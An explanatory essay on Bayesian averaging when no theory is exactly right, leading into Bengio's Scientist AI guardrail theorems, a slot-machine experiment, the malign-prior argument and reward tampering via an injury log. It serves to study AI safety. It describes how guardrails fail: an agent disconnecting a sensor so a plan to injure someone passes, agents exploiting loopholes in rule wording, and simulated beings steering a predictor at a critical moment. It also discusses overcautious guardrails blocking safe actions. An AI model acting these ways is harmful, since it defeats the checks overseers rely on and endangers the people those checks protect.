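If we change the coin example slightly, the posterior does settle, and the forecasts get worse as it does. Suppose the coin is fair and the two theories put the probability of heads at 0.4 and 0.7. With prior weights of 2/3 and 1/3, the initial forecast equals the true probability, since 2/3 × 0.4 + 1/3 × 0.7 = 0.5. Suppose also that exactly half of the tosses land heads.

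| Tosses so far | Posterior of the 0.4 theory | Predicted probability of heads | Expected excess log loss on the next toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.667 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.796 | 0.461 | 0.003 |
| 50 | 0.983 | 0.405 | 0.018 |
| 100 | 0.999 | 0.400 | 0.020 |

The KL divergence from the fair coin is 0.020 for the 0.4 theory and 0.087 for the 0.7 theory, so each toss moves the log odds toward 0.4 by 0.067 on average. The 0.7 theory can still be ahead for a while by chance. After 100 tosses it is ahead if 56 or more were heads, which happens about 14 per cent of the time. In the long run the forecaster becomes certain of the 0.4 theory, so learning makes its initially perfect forecast worse.

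Bayes' rule treats the list as containing one theory that produced all the data, and it works out which one that is likely to be. It does not look for the weights that would make the combined forecast accurate. McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues (2025), in *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, make the difference exact. For n independent observations, the posterior is the set of weights Q that minimizes

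(average over Q of each theory's log loss per observation) + KL(Q ‖ prior) / n

The second term vanishes as n grows, leaving the first, which is lowest when all the weight is on the single best theory. In the coin example, weights of 2/3 and 1/3 give an average excess loss of 0.043, about twice that of the 0.4 theory alone, yet the averaged forecast has zero excess loss. The theories err in opposite directions, so their errors cancel when the forecasts are combined, but scoring the theories separately penalizes each error.

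The mixture bound still holds here, in a weaker sense. Its derivation doesn't require a theory to be true, so the averaged forecast is never far behind the best single theory on the list. With a prior of 2/3 on the 0.4 theory, it can trail that theory by at most 0.41 nats in total. But it falls behind the fixed 2/3 and 1/3 combination by about 21 nats in the first 1,000 tosses, and the gap keeps growing. For the averaged forecast to do about as well as such combinations, they have to be on the list as theories themselves, which is easy to arrange with two coins but usually impractical with large models.

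McLatchie and colleagues propose replacing the average of the theories' losses in the objective with the loss of the averaged forecast, while keeping the prior term. The weights still converge on the true theory if there is one, and otherwise on the combination that predicts best, which for the coin is 2/3 and 1/3. They argue that this matches how scientists think about anomalies such as the Hubble tension, a disagreement between the measured expansion rate of the universe and the rate that the standard model of cosmology predicts. More data that a model cannot explain should not make anyone surer of the model's best-fitting version. However, there is no longer a simple rule for updating the weights after each observation, and even simple models have no explicit formula for them.

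### Good log loss with bad predictions

The coin forecaster at least ends up with the best single theory, but Grünwald and van Ommen found that in ordinary linear regression a forecaster can do much worse over a long stretch of data. In their simulation, each data point had a 50 per cent chance of being "easy", meaning that every input and the output were exactly zero. In the other points, the inputs varied and the output was a tenth of the sum of four inputs, plus noise. The theories were linear models with up to 50 inputs that all assumed the same amount of noise everywhere. The four-input model had the right formula, so the only mistake was the assumption about noise.

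The posterior moved to models with far more than four inputs, even though the easy points lie exactly on the correct line. For about the first 100 data points, the squared error was about three times that of the best model, and the forecasts implied more accuracy than they had. When the simulated noise really was constant, the same method did very well. The posterior eventually recovered, but this took much longer when the models could have up to 100 inputs instead of 50. Grünwald and van Ommen infer that with infinitely many inputs it might never recover. They did not prove this, and they call their example "evilly chosen". Grünwald and John Langford had earlier proved that the failure can be permanent in a more artificial classification problem.

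Over the same stretch, the averaged forecast had an excellent log loss, and at around 90 data points it was more than 30 nats ahead of the best single model. If the list and the prior had been right, the chance of such a lead would have been below e^(−30), or about one in ten trillion. The complicated models had jointly produced a very narrow forecast at the easy points, which improved the log loss there by more than the errors at the other points worsened it. No single model on the list could make a forecast of that shape, so although low log loss goes with low squared error for each model separately, it did not for the average.

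This limits the practical value of log-loss optimality. Hutter's result about decisions assumes that the true theory is on the list. Without that assumption, a forecaster can have a better log loss than every available theory and still make worse decisions than the best of them. An average that beats all its members by 30 nats is a reason to suspect that the true theory is missing, because such a lead would be improbable if it were on the list.

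### Tempering the likelihood

The repair that Grünwald and van Ommen propose is to give the data less influence, by raising the likelihood to a power η between 0 and 1:

tempered posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^η

At η = 1 this is Bayes' rule, and at η = 0 the data have no effect. For each candidate η, their method, SafeBayes, goes through the data in order and scores the forecasts of a single theory drawn at random from the tempered posterior. It then picks the η with the lowest expected total loss. Because the forecasts are not averaged across theories, this loss is low only if the posterior favors theories that predict well by themselves. In one example with 100 data points, SafeBayes chose an η of about 0.4. It clearly outperformed standard averaging when the noise assumption was wrong and was nearly as good when the assumption was right. Choosing η by the marginal likelihood did not work,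 because that criterion also rewards good predictions that come only from averaging. Grünwald and van Ommen still recommend the ordinary average for anyone who cares only about log loss.

Tempering does little for the coin. With η = 0.5, each toss moves the log odds half as far, so the forecaster needs 200 tosses instead of 100 to become equally sure of 0.4. In *Predictive performance of power posteriors*, McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024) prove that whenever the posterior concentrates as data accumulate, all fixed values of η give nearly the same forecasts in moderate-to-large samples. If the best single theory is miscalibrated, the tempered forecasts are too. Tempering can still help in small samples. The proof does not cover Bayesian neural networks, because their posteriors do not concentrate in the required way.

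A power that shrinks as the data grow can keep the weights from concentrating on one hypothesis. With equal priors on 0.4 and 0.7, a power of about 10.4 divided by the number of tosses would hold the weights near 2/3 and 1/3 indefinitely, but finding the figure of 10.4 requires knowing that the coin is fair. Methods that tune the power on the data sometimes produce a similarly shrinking power. Ray, Avella Medina and Rush (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering*, simulated a regression in which the model left out a relevant variable, with up to 5,000 data points. The powers chosen by SafeBayes approached a constant, while those chosen by Bayesian cross-validation, which picks the power that best predicts held-out points, fell roughly in inverse proportion to the number of data points.

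At that rate, the total influence of the data stays fixed no matter how much data there is. Ray and colleagues prove that the power must shrink more slowly for the usual large-sample guarantee to hold, namely that the posterior narrows to a bell curve around the maximum likelihood estimate. A forecaster who tempers enough to stop the weights from collapsing onto one wrong theory therefore also loses the assurance that they would settle on the right one if it were among the candidates.

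## Why would averaged predictions be safer to act on?

A forecaster who averages over theories is less likely to be certain of something false, and Bengio's safety proposal relies on that. If one credible explanation of the data predicts a disaster and another doesn't, the average shows a substantial risk that a forecaster using only the reassuring explanation would miss. But a theory with little weight adds little to the average, even if it is true. Bengio and his colleagues have therefore looked for a stricter rule that still works when the true theory seems improbable.

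### How the proposal developed

In his May 2023 post *AI Scientists*, Bengio argued that safety tests are only spot checks, which reveal little about situations the testers didn't try. It would be better to check each action just before the system carries it out, but people can't do that at scale, so another program has to. Bengio argued that a capable network trained in the usual way is unsuitable because it may rely on only one of the many theories that fit its data. He proposed a check, now usually called a guardrail, that estimates the posterior predictive probability of major harm and refuses any action for which that probability exceeds "a tiny but human-chosen threshold".

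The post also says that larger networks, trained for longer, are "guaranteed" to converge on the Bayesian answers. The best possible solution to a suitable training objective does give those answers, but training is not guaranteed to find it.

In February 2024, Bengio described a stricter criterion, under which an AI should refuse an action if any plausible theory predicts that it would cause major harm, regardless of the averaged prediction. That August, he and six co-authors developed this idea into theorems and a small experiment, which they published at a 2025 conference on uncertainty in AI. Bengio's accompanying post, *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, describes the aim as an upper limit on risk, recalculated for every context while the system runs.

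The Scientist AI paper of February 2025 proposed using a non-agentic predictor for scientific research, for help with designing safer superintelligence, and as a guardrail on other AI systems. Bengio and colleagues would adapt existing language models as guardrails in the short term, but train a new system from scratch in the long term, because a model that imitates people might also pick up human-like goals. They require the guardrail to be at least as capable as the AI it checks, since a more capable agent could find ways around it. Work in 2026 added a training design and a safety theorem for the predictor.

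### The argument from overconfidence

The case for averaging starts from the claim that data rarely single out one explanation. Suppose a chemical plant's records show that a valve is open whenever the pressure in a tank is low. Opening the valve may lower the pressure, or a controller may open the valve in response to low pressure, with the valve itself having no effect on the tank. Both explanations can fit the records perfectly, no matter how many years the records cover. But if the pressure is rising dangerously and an AI proposes to open the valve, only the first explanation predicts that this will help.

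A Markov equivalence class is a set of causal structures that we cannot tell apart by observation alone. Experiments can separate them, and in the plant somebody could open the valve on a quiet day. But some experiments are impossible, and Bengio's example in 2023 was that we cannot move the sun. He also accepts that more data usually rule out theories very quickly, although there are infinitely many to begin with. For safety, it matters whether the remaining theories predict different outcomes for the action under consideration, and that depends on the case.

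Bengio and colleagues argue that ordinary training may commit to one explanation arbitrarily, because keeping the others does not improve the training objective. They compare this with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to maximize reward. Such a system can stop at any one strategy that scores well, whereas some other objectives push it to find all of them.

It is less clear how often trained networks settle on one explanation. Bengio cites well-documented failures of networks on inputs unlike their training data, but a network can fail on such inputs for many reasons. Ordinary training can also produce the right average, as it would for the network trained on the records of 10,000 buttons. The worry applies mainly to questions that have no such record. There is only one world, so no dataset shows how often worlds like ours obey one law of nature rather than another.

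An averaged prediction still reflects a danger that only some explanations predict. With equal weights on the two accounts of the valve, the probability that opening it will fail is at least one half, which an operator would want to know. The average is also the probability to use when calculating expected gain or loss. Suppose pressing the button brings a gain of 1 and harm brings a loss of 100. Pressing is worthwhile only if the probability of harm is below 0.01. After three safe presses, the averaged risk of 0.10 gives an expected loss of 9, so pressing is not worthwhile. Someone who had picked theory A, under which the button is always safe, would press it and expect to gain 1.

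Averaging prevents unjustified certainty in either direction, so it can lower the estimated risk as well as raise it. If the most probable theory predicted that harm was certain, averaging in theories that predict less risk would lower the estimate. Avoiding unjustified certainty still helps with safety, because wrongly refusing a safe action usually does less harm than taking a catastrophic one.

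### When the instructions are ambiguous

The same reasoning applies to uncertainty about what people want, where the theories are different readings of an instruction. Suppose a company tells an AI agent never to delete customer data, and the agent proposes to erase the records of closed accounts to save space. The deletion is allowed if "customer" means somebody who has an account now, but it breaks the rule if "customer" means anybody who has ever had one. If the two readings have probabilities of 0.85 and 0.15 given the evidence, the averaged probability of a violation is 0.15, whereas a system that used only the more likely reading would put it at zero.

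This matters more for an agent that works hard at its goal. An agent searching through thousands of plans will tend to find ones that follow a rule's wording but defeat its purpose, because those are often the easiest ways to reach its goal. A plan that exploits a loophole in one reading of the rule is less likely to pass a guardrail that also accounts for the other readings.

Each possible meaning of "harm" needs a weight in the average. Bengio proposes that people describe the harm they care about in ordinary language, perhaps through a democratic process or with a document such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The AI would then infer the possible meanings and their weights from everything else that people have written. He doesn't want people to label examples of harm instead, because a network could too easily learn the quirks of the examples. His approach relies on the AI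 considering the right meaning and not mistaking recorded harm for harm itself.

The guardrail in the Scientist AI paper generates plausible readings of the safety rule, estimates the probability that the proposed output violates at least one of them, and rejects the output if that probability is above a threshold. This is stricter than averaging, and the difference matters a lot when the alarming reading has a low weight. In the example of the closed accounts, the average is 0.15, but the deletion certainly violates at least one plausible reading. With a threshold of 0.20, the guardrail would block the deletion, while a rule based on the average would allow it. Bengio and colleagues use both formulations in different parts of the paper, and elsewhere they recommend acting on the "expected probability of harm", which is the average.

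### How an average can drown a warning

In their 2024 paper, Bengio and colleagues illustrate the problem with a committee of wise people. Each member has a theory that fits the available data equally well, and one unknown member has the correct one. Averaging their estimates of harm gives each member an equal vote, which works well if the correct member is in the majority. But if one of 100 members predicts that an action is certain to do harm and the others predict no harm, the average risk is 0.01. A guardrail with a threshold of 0.05 would allow the action, even though harm is certain if the lone dissenter is right.

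This isn't obviously a mistake. If the weights are right, the dissenter is correct in only one out of 100 such committees, so 0.01 is an accurate estimate of the risk. Someone willing to accept a risk of 0.05 should accept this one.

The better reason for going beyond the average is that the weights on the theories may be wrong. In the button example, moving 0.25 of the prior from theory A, under which the button is always safe, to theory C, under which the fourth press does harm, would raise the averaged risk after three safe presses from 0.10 to 0.46. Records that stop at three presses could not show which prior was better, no matter how many we had. A guarantee that holds for a wide range of priors would be valuable for decisions people can make only once.

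The true risk can't be higher than the estimate of the committee's most worried member, because one of the members is correct. But real theories are not equally plausible, and with enough of them, at least one will predict disaster from any action. A usable rule therefore has to consider only the theories that are plausible enough, without excluding the true one.

In a February 2024 post, Bengio suggested looking for a theory whose posterior, multiplied by the probability of harm it predicts, exceeds a threshold. At the same threshold, this rule is never more cautious than averaging, because the average is the sum of those products over all the theories and so is at least as large as any one of them. After three safe presses, the largest product is 0.072, for theory C, while the average is 0.10. Searching for a single theory makes a guardrail stricter than averaging only if the threshold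 is lower or if the rule treats plausibility and harm separately, as the later theorems do.

### Choosing a cautious theory

The simplest theorem applies under the conditions for posterior consistency given in the previous section, which include independent observations. The true theory's posterior probability then eventually becomes the highest and remains so.

Bengio and colleagues choose the theory with the largest product of posterior and predicted harm, as before. They then compare the threshold with the harm that this theory predicts, leaving out its posterior. Proposition 3.3 of their paper states that, with enough data, this figure is at least as high as the true probability of harm. The proof is short. Call the chosen theory c and the true theory t. Once t has the highest posterior,

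P(t | D) × harm(c) ≥ P(c | D) × harm(c) ≥ P(t | D) × harm(t)

The left-hand inequality holds because t has at least as much weight as c, and the right-hand one because c was the theory with the largest product. Dividing by P(t | D) gives harm(c) ≥ harm(t).

After three safe presses of the button, the products are 0 for theory A, 0.032 for theory B and 0.072 for theory C. The rule selects C and sets the limit on risk at 1, so it would block the next press under any threshold below 1.

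The theorem doesn't specify how much data is enough, and before that point the rule can fail badly. Suppose a theory with a posterior of 0.9 predicts harm with probability 0.02, and another with a posterior of 0.01 predicts certain harm. The products are 0.018 and 0.010, so the rule selects the first theory and gives a limit of 0.02. If the second theory is true, the probability of harm is actually 1. The rule isn't safe for a system that has just started to learn, or for one whose theories agree about all the data it will ever receive.

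The assumption that observations are independent is also unrealistic for an agent, because its actions affect what it observes next. The remaining theorems do not require this assumption.

### How far can the true theory fall?

If the observations are not independent, the true theory may never dominate the posterior. But it is unlikely to lose nearly all its weight, because it tends to predict what happens better than its rivals do. Proposition 4.2, described in the previous section, guarantees that with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior never falls below δ times its prior.

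To see why, let w be the current weight of the true theory, p(z) the probability it gives to the next observation z, and m(z) the averaged probability of z. Bayes' rule changes w to w × p(z)/m(z), so 1/w changes to (1/w) × m(z)/p(z). The observations really do follow p, so the expected new value of 1/w is

Σ p(z) × (1/w) × m(z)/p(z) = (1/w) × Σ m(z) ≤ 1/w

The sum covers the observations that are possible if the theory is true. Their averaged probabilities add up to at most 1, so the expected value of 1/w cannot rise.

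Suppose theory B is true, so that each press of the button does harm half the time. Let w be B's posterior probability. Before any press, w equals the prior, 0.35, and 1/w is 2.86. If the first press does harm, A and C are ruled out, so w and 1/w both become 1. If the press is safe, w drops to 0.212 and 1/w rises to 4.71. These outcomes are equally likely, so the expected value of 1/w after the press is the average of 1 and 4.71, which is still 2.86.

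The rest of the argument uses an inequality that the mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939. If a quantity is never negative and never rises in expectation, the probability that it ever reaches k times its starting value is at most 1/k. Since 1/w reaches 1/δ times its initial value when w falls to δ times the prior, setting k to 1/δ shows that the probability of this ever happening is at most δ. The bound covers the whole future, so an agent can check the rule as often as it likes without weakening the guarantee.

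It follows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true risk is no higher than the largest product of a theory's posterior and its predicted harm, divided by δ times the true theory's prior. This limit is often useless. If theory C is true and δ is 0.1, the limit after three safe presses is 0.072 divided by 0.005, or about 14, which rules out nothing because no probability can exceed 1.

### The set of plausible theories

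Bengio and colleagues get a better limit by ranking the theories by posterior and keeping only those near the top. They choose a number α between 0 and 1 and keep a theory if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of itself and all the theories ranked above it. The guardrail then takes the highest probability of harm that any of the remaining theories predicts.

By Proposition 4.4, if α is less than δ times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory is always in the set. This is because its posterior stays above δ times its prior, which is more than α, and the combined posterior in the test can't exceed 1. By Proposition 4.5, as long as the true theory is in the set, the highest prediction of harm in the set is at least as high as the true risk, at every time and for every action.

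After three safe presses of the button, the ranking is as follows.

| Theory | Posterior | Combined posterior down to this theory | Posterior divided by combined posterior | Predicted harm on the fourth press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: always safe | 0.865 | 0.865 | 1 | 0 |
| C: harm on the fourth press | 0.072 | 0.937 | 0.077 | 1 |
| B: harm half the time | 0.063 | 1 | 0.063 | 0.5 |

With α = 0.07, the set contains A and C, so the limit on the risk is 1. With α = 0.1, it contains only A, so the limit is 0. The average risk is 0.10 whatever the value of α. The cautious rule can therefore be less cautious than the average if α is too high, and a small change in α can reverse the decision.

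If C is true, the theorem's guarantee covers neither setting of α. The prior of C is 0.05, so α would have to be below 0.05 × δ, which is 0.005 for a guarantee that holds with 90 per cent probability. The setting of 0.07 gives the right warning here, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

In general, nobody knows the prior of the true theory, because nobody knows which theory is true. Under a length prior, α may have to be extremely small. If the true theory takes 1,000 bits to write down, its prior is 2^(−1,000) before scaling, and α has to be below about 10^(−301). The set could then include an enormous number of theories, many with nothing in their favor except that the data have not yet refuted them. In less extreme cases, a much larger α would often keep the true theory in the set, because that theory usually gains weight as data arrive, but a designer who relies on this gives up the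 guarantee.

*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, an essay posted on an online forum, objects that the limit on harm is meaningless if the set of theories doesn't include the true one. Confirming that it does would require checking that the system's picture of the world is accurate wherever harm could occur, which the essay argues is the original safety problem again. The objection is right about the theorem, but a guardrail could still be useful without the theorem. The rule blocks a harmful action whenever some theory in the set predicts the harm, even if that theory is wrong about much else. Bengio and colleagues hope to find limits that need only partial explanations, like the stories people tell themselves about what could go wrong, so that no single theory would have to describe the whole world correctly.

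The theorems also assume a "Bayesian oracle", a system that knows the exact posterior and can compute how much harm each theory predicts. A co-author who introduced the paper by Bengio and colleagues to forum readers agreed that obtaining the oracle is probably the hard part, and described the goal as "a safety case involving proofs" rather than a formal proof of safety. Finding the set of plausible theories is even harder than approximating the posterior, because it requires ranking theories as well as averaging over them.

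### An experiment with exploding slot machines

Bengio and colleagues compared the rules on a version of the multi-armed bandit problem small enough for exact calculation. In this problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among slot machines, or arms, and learns how well each one pays.

The agent chose among ten arms. Each arm had ten features that could be present or absent, chosen at random at the start of an episode and visible to the agent. A hidden list of ten zeros and ones determined which features added to the reward. An arm's expected reward was the number of such features it had, and the actual reward varied around this with a standard deviation of 1. Each of the 1,024 possible lists was a theory, and the agent began with equal weights on all of them. It tended to choose arms with higher expected rewards, with some randomness.

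If a reward exceeded a certain limit, the bandit exploded and the episode ended. The limit was about 4.1, the best arm's expected reward averaged over many random set-ups. This made the most profitable arms the most dangerous, which the researchers intended to resemble real cases where profit conflicts with safety. An episode lasted at most 25 choices and ended early if the guardrail rejected every arm.

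The experiment compared four kinds of guardrail over 10,000 episodes for each setting. One used the plain average, one used the theory with the largest product, and one used the set of plausible theories, with various values of α. The fourth, included for comparison, was given the true hidden list. Each guardrail rejected an arm if it calculated a probability of explosion above a threshold.

| Guardrail | Deaths | Reward |
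|---|---|---|
| True hidden list | Near zero at strict thresholds, frequent at a threshold of 0.1 | Generally higher than with the plain average at looser thresholds |
| Plain average | Zero at strict thresholds, frequent at looser ones | Generally lower than with the true list at looser thresholds |
| Largest product | Few | Low |
| Plausible set, α near 0 | Few, even at looser thresholds | Low, because it rejected almost every arm |
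| Plausible set, middling α | Similar to the plain average, sometimes more | Similar to the plain average, sometimes less |
| Plausible set, α near 1 | Frequent | Higher up to a point, but early deaths reduced it at a threshold of 0.1 |

Even perfect knowledge did not prevent deaths at a threshold of 0.1, because the risks accumulate. If every choice carries a 10 per cent risk, the probability of an explosion within 25 choices is about 93 per cent. A threshold that seems reasonable for one action can therefore be much too high for an agent that takes thousands.

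The plain average did well at strict thresholds, and no setting of the cautious rule was clearly better. But the experiment was about as favorable to averaging as it could be, because the program drew the hidden list from the same distribution the agent used as its prior, so the agent's weights were right by construction. When the weights are right, no other forecast has a lower expected log loss, as the previous section showed. The cautious rules are meant for cases where the prior is badly wrong, which the experiment didn't include.

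The first move of an episode shows why the agent could not act under very cautious settings. Before the agent has seen any rewards, all 1,024 theories have the same weight, and a value of α below 1/1,024 keeps them all. In one of these theories, every feature pays, so an arm with four features has an expected reward of 4 and explodes about 45 per cent of the time. The cautious rule therefore rejects that arm at a threshold of 0.1. The averaged risk for the same arm is only about 7 per cent, so an agent using the plain average can try it and learn from the result. An agent that cannot try any arm gets no evidence to rule out the theories that predict high risk.

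Bengio and colleagues also measured how often the limit held over 10,000 episodes in which the agent chose arms at random, without rejections or deaths. The theorem guarantees that the risk reported by the plausible-set rule will be at least the true risk with probability at least 1 − 1,024α. When α is above 1/1,024, this probability bound is negative, so it guarantees nothing. At larger values of α, the limit held much more often than the theorem required.

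However, the rule with a large α usually underestimated the risk of arms whose true risk was 0.5. Its good overall record came from safer arms, where an underestimate would have mattered less. A guardrail can be right about most actions and still miss the dangerous ones, so its accuracy has to be measured specifically on dangerous actions.

### The cost of too much caution

The first open problem that Bengio and colleagues list is how to limit overcaution. Some simple theories will fit any amount of data and still predict harm from a safe action, so a rule that judges actions by the worst plausible theory will keep blocking it.

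Suppose there is a new button and a richer set of theories, with half the prior on the theory that the button is always safe. The other half is divided among theories under which the first harm comes on press 1, 2, 3 and so on, with a weight of 0.5/(n(n + 1)) for press n. After m safe presses, the theory that the next press will do harm has a posterior of 1/(m + 2)². No other theory predicts harm on that press, so this is also the averaged risk. It falls to 0.8 per cent after nine safe presses, and someone with a threshold of 1 per cent could then go ahead. The cautious rule with α = 0.0001 reports a risk of 1 until after 99 safe presses, which will never happen if only the agent can press the button, because the rule stops it from pressing.

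Bengio thinks errors on the side of caution are less dangerous. A network that wrongly treats a bad theory as plausible will reject some safe actions, but one that overlooks a good theory may confidently approve a catastrophic action. He suggests giving the AI all the theories in the scientific literature, so that it would at least consider every danger people already know how to foresee. Too much caution can also be dangerous, though, because people will be tempted to loosen or turn off a guardrail that blocks nearly everything.

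Bengio and colleagues propose letting a mentor gather the evidence by demonstrating harmless behavior, an idea from earlier work by Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter. If a person who understood the button pressed it 99 times, the alarming theory would drop out of the set and the agent could take over pressing it. In the Scientist AI paper, a guardrail can similarly pass doubtful cases to a human. This works best for actions that people already know to be safe. It helps less with a new drug or an unfamiliar kind of machine, where the mentor may know no more than the agent and would have to take the risk instead.

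*Learning When Not to Learn* (2026) studies an agent that has no mentor. In each round, the agent sees an input and may abstain, which always gives a reward of zero. This option makes it possible to study learning when a single mistake could be irreparable, but it assumes that doing nothing is safe. When a system recommends emergency treatment, refusing to act can also kill the patient. Its guardrail would have to estimate the harm from refusing as well as from acting, and the most alarming plausible theory might well predict unacceptable harm from both.

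## Can an exact Bayesian predictor still give dangerous answers?

The bounds on harm in the previous section assume an oracle that computes the exact posterior. Nobody can build one, but the assumption is useful because any danger that remains can't be due to faulty computation. An exact predictor could still mislead people if its prior favors theories in which somebody is trying to manipulate it, or if it predicts what people will record instead of what will happen. An agent could also exploit the predictor's uncertainty, and publishing a forecast can change the outcome.

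### Theories with somebody inside them

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in a 2016 blog post that Solomonoff's prior may be "malign". The prior favors short programs regardless of how long they take to run, so it can favor a very short program that simulates a whole universe for billions of years. He argued that some of these universes would contain intelligent beings, and that some of those beings would try to influence anyone who used the prior to make decisions.

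Mark Xu (2020) describes in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* how intelligent beings in a simple simulated universe could manipulate a predictor. Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by a few fixed rules, takes only a few bytes to specify. Xu guesses that the rules, a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life and a procedure for reading off an output would take about 16 bytes in total, though he allows a range of 10 to 1,000. The beings could discover that their physics is simple and conclude that their universe has a noticeable weight in the prior. They could then work out which cells a short program would probably read, and take control of those cells. At first they would output the same data that a predictor in another universe was receiving, so that their program gained weight. When that predictor faced an important decision, they would output whatever suited their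 aims.

The resulting theory resembles theory C, under which a button is safe for three presses and harmful on the fourth. The resulting theory fits all the data so far and is wrong only when it matters. One objection is that a program that predicts correctly and then changes course must be longer than one that never changes. Xu replies that the program doesn't need to specify the change, because the simulated beings' decisions produce it.

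Such a program could compete with the true theory of a camera's output because the true theory is long too. It has to specify the laws of physics and where in the universe the camera is. Xu estimates that picking out an important decision that somebody makes with one particular version of the prior takes at least a megabyte. The beings save some of those bits because they care only about predictors worth influencing. Xu supposes that between one universe in a million and one in a billion uses a version of the prior that favors the beings, and that one decision in a thousand is important. Ignoring the other cases would save them 30 to 40 bits, and saving 30 bits multiplies a theory's weight by about a billion.

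These numbers are guesses, and the conclusion depends on the difference between two unknown lengths. A 10-bit difference in either direction gives odds of about a thousand to one, and more data will not change those odds until the beings interfere.

The limit on total log loss does not rule out the attack. If the true theory takes a megabyte, or 8 million bits, the limit is about 5.5 million nats, which allows 800,000 predictions that each give the actual outcome a probability of one in a thousand. An exact predictor would drop a program as soon as it made a flatly wrong prediction, but somebody may already have acted on that prediction. A commenter on Cole Wyeth's *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025) points out that a hidden agent can predict well on average and still choose when to make its one deliberate error. The cautious rule from the previous section offers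 some protection, because a misleading theory can lower the average risk but not the highest risk in a set that includes the true theory.

### Could the beings carry out the plan?

The blogger nostalgebraist doubts this argument in *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?* (2024). No computer can calculate the universal prior, so beings inside a program could not study it by simulating someone who uses it, even though they could influence it. They could simulate people who use a practical approximation. But a practical approximation would favor fast programs, and a program that simulates whole galaxies to produce a few bits is extremely slow, so the beings could not influence the approximation.

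A commenter replies that influence does not require a complete simulation. For example, one of ten experts advising a government can guess which signals will win its trust without building a copy of it. Xu also thinks that priors that penalize long running times might reduce the problem, but that a universe with unusually fast beings could still dominate.

Wyeth was skeptical of the argument at first but came to take it more seriously. Solomonoff's method treats its data only as a string of symbols. Its prior doesn't include the information that the predictor is a physical machine, or that somebody built it to help with decisions, so the data could as easily have come from the inside of a star. A theory in which somebody deliberately simulates decision-makers explains why the data come from a decision-maker's sensors. The theory gains weight for explaining this, even though the machine's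 builders already knew where the data came from.

Wyeth still thinks the prior is probably not malign in practice, because the attack has many requirements. The other universe must be simple and must produce intelligent life fairly early. The beings need enormous computing power and a strong desire to influence other universes, and they may have to coordinate with rivals with different goals. Their theory also loses weight every time an important decision passes without interference.

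Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher on the mathematical theory of agents, argues in a review of Xu's post that the problem extends beyond Solomonoff's prior and threatens any system that prefers simple explanations, has theories about its own observations, and is intelligent enough to work out which civilizations might run simulations. Her argument is informal, and she leaves the mathematics for later.

David Matolcsi's *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024) makes the argument without the universal prior. In its example, people ask an honest oracle whether their president will be happier in ten years if they go to war or if they give in to an enemy's demands. The oracle calculates that it is probably in a simulation, because simulating such a moment takes little compute. It then predicts whatever the likely simulators would arrange for it to observe, which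 may have nothing to do with how a real war would go.

Matolcsi attributes the problem mainly to the question people asked. They asked for a probability, but a good decision also depends on how much is at stake in each case. If the oracle assigns a 99 per cent probability to being in a simulation, but a real decision affects a million times as much as a simulated one, then the real case counts about 10,000 times as much once probability and stakes are combined. The advice should therefore be based almost entirely on the real case. He also doubts that the argument will matter much in practice for some time.

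### Does a prior over causal models escape?

Bengio and colleagues (2026) propose a broad prior over causal models that gives more weight to those with short descriptions. They expect the models that could support a difficult and harmful plan to make up only a small part of the space, because most mechanisms lack the coordinated structure such a plan needs. This does not answer Christiano's argument, because the coordination he describes comes from running a short program and appears nowhere in its text, and the proposed models can include computer code of any length.

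A more promising difference is what the theories describe. Solomonoff's theories predict a stream of symbols. The causal models assign probabilities to statements about the world, such as whether it rains in Montreal on a certain date, and don't model how statements are selected for the dataset. A theory should therefore gain less by explaining why the data come from one particular camera, which was the advantage Wyeth identified. This makes the attack harder but not impossible, since a theory in which somebody simulates Montreal can still be right about the rain. Bengio and colleagues prove their safety result relative to the posterior and treat the possibility that somebody has engineered the prior to steer events as a separate concern.

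### Harm that happens and harm that people record

An exact predictor can also give a correct answer to the wrong question. Suppose a predictor learns about harm from a factory's injury log. One theory is that the log shows harm when somebody has been hurt. Another is that it shows harm when the recording system registers an injury. The theories make the same predictions as long as the recording system works.

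Bengio and colleagues analyze this case in their 2024 paper on Bayesian oracles. While recording works, both theories give each entry the same probability. The ratio of their posteriors therefore stays equal to the ratio of their priors, and careful record-keeping doesn't favor the theory about real injuries. If recording ever fails, the entries follow the other theory, and the ratio shifts toward it.

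Suppose the theory about injuries starts with odds of 9 to 1 over the theory about records. After a thousand correct entries, the odds are still 9 to 1. Then a sensor breaks, a worker is hurt, and the log shows no harm. If the theory about injuries, which allows for logging errors, gives this entry a probability of 1 per cent, and the theory about records gives it 99 per cent, the odds become 11 to 1 against the theory about injuries. A second such failure makes them more than 1,000 to 1 against it. The predictor has applied Bayes' rule correctly, and it now gives a probability above 99.9 per cent to the theory that "harm" means an entry in the log.

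A guardrail that uses this predictor would approve a plan to disconnect the sensor and then injure someone. An agent that looks for profitable plans might well find such a plan, because disconnecting a sensor is often easier than making a factory safe.

The cautious rule gives partial protection here too. Bengio and colleagues show that, if the rule includes enough theories, both theories will very probably be in the plausible set as long as the recording system has not failed. If the true theory counts tampering with the records as a harm in itself, the guardrail can block the first attempt. But this protection only holds if the recording system has not already failed, and sensors can also break by accident.

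### Asking for the truth instead of the report

The factory log is an example of a wider problem that Christiano and colleagues named "eliciting latent knowledge" in 2021. A good theory of the factory may include a hidden variable for whether somebody was hurt, because injuries help predict hospital visits and days off work. The problem is getting the system to report that variable when people can check its answers only against what they can observe. The answers to "Was anybody hurt?" and "What would an inspector conclude?" will match whenever inspectors are right.

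In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues propose marking in the data the difference between a report of a claim and the claim itself. "The log showed no injuries" goes in as a report, with its source and date. "Nobody was injured" is a separate statement, whose probability the predictor has to estimate. Their own example is a claim by the Flat Earth Society that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward. The data record that the society said this, but the claim should get a very low probability because it conflicts with nearly everything else.

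With two statements instead of one, a failed log is evidence that the log is unreliable and no longer changes what "injured" means. Bengio and colleagues also expect theories about real events to do better than theories about reports alone. A single injury can explain a hospital bill, an absence and a worried email, which would otherwise each need a separate explanation.

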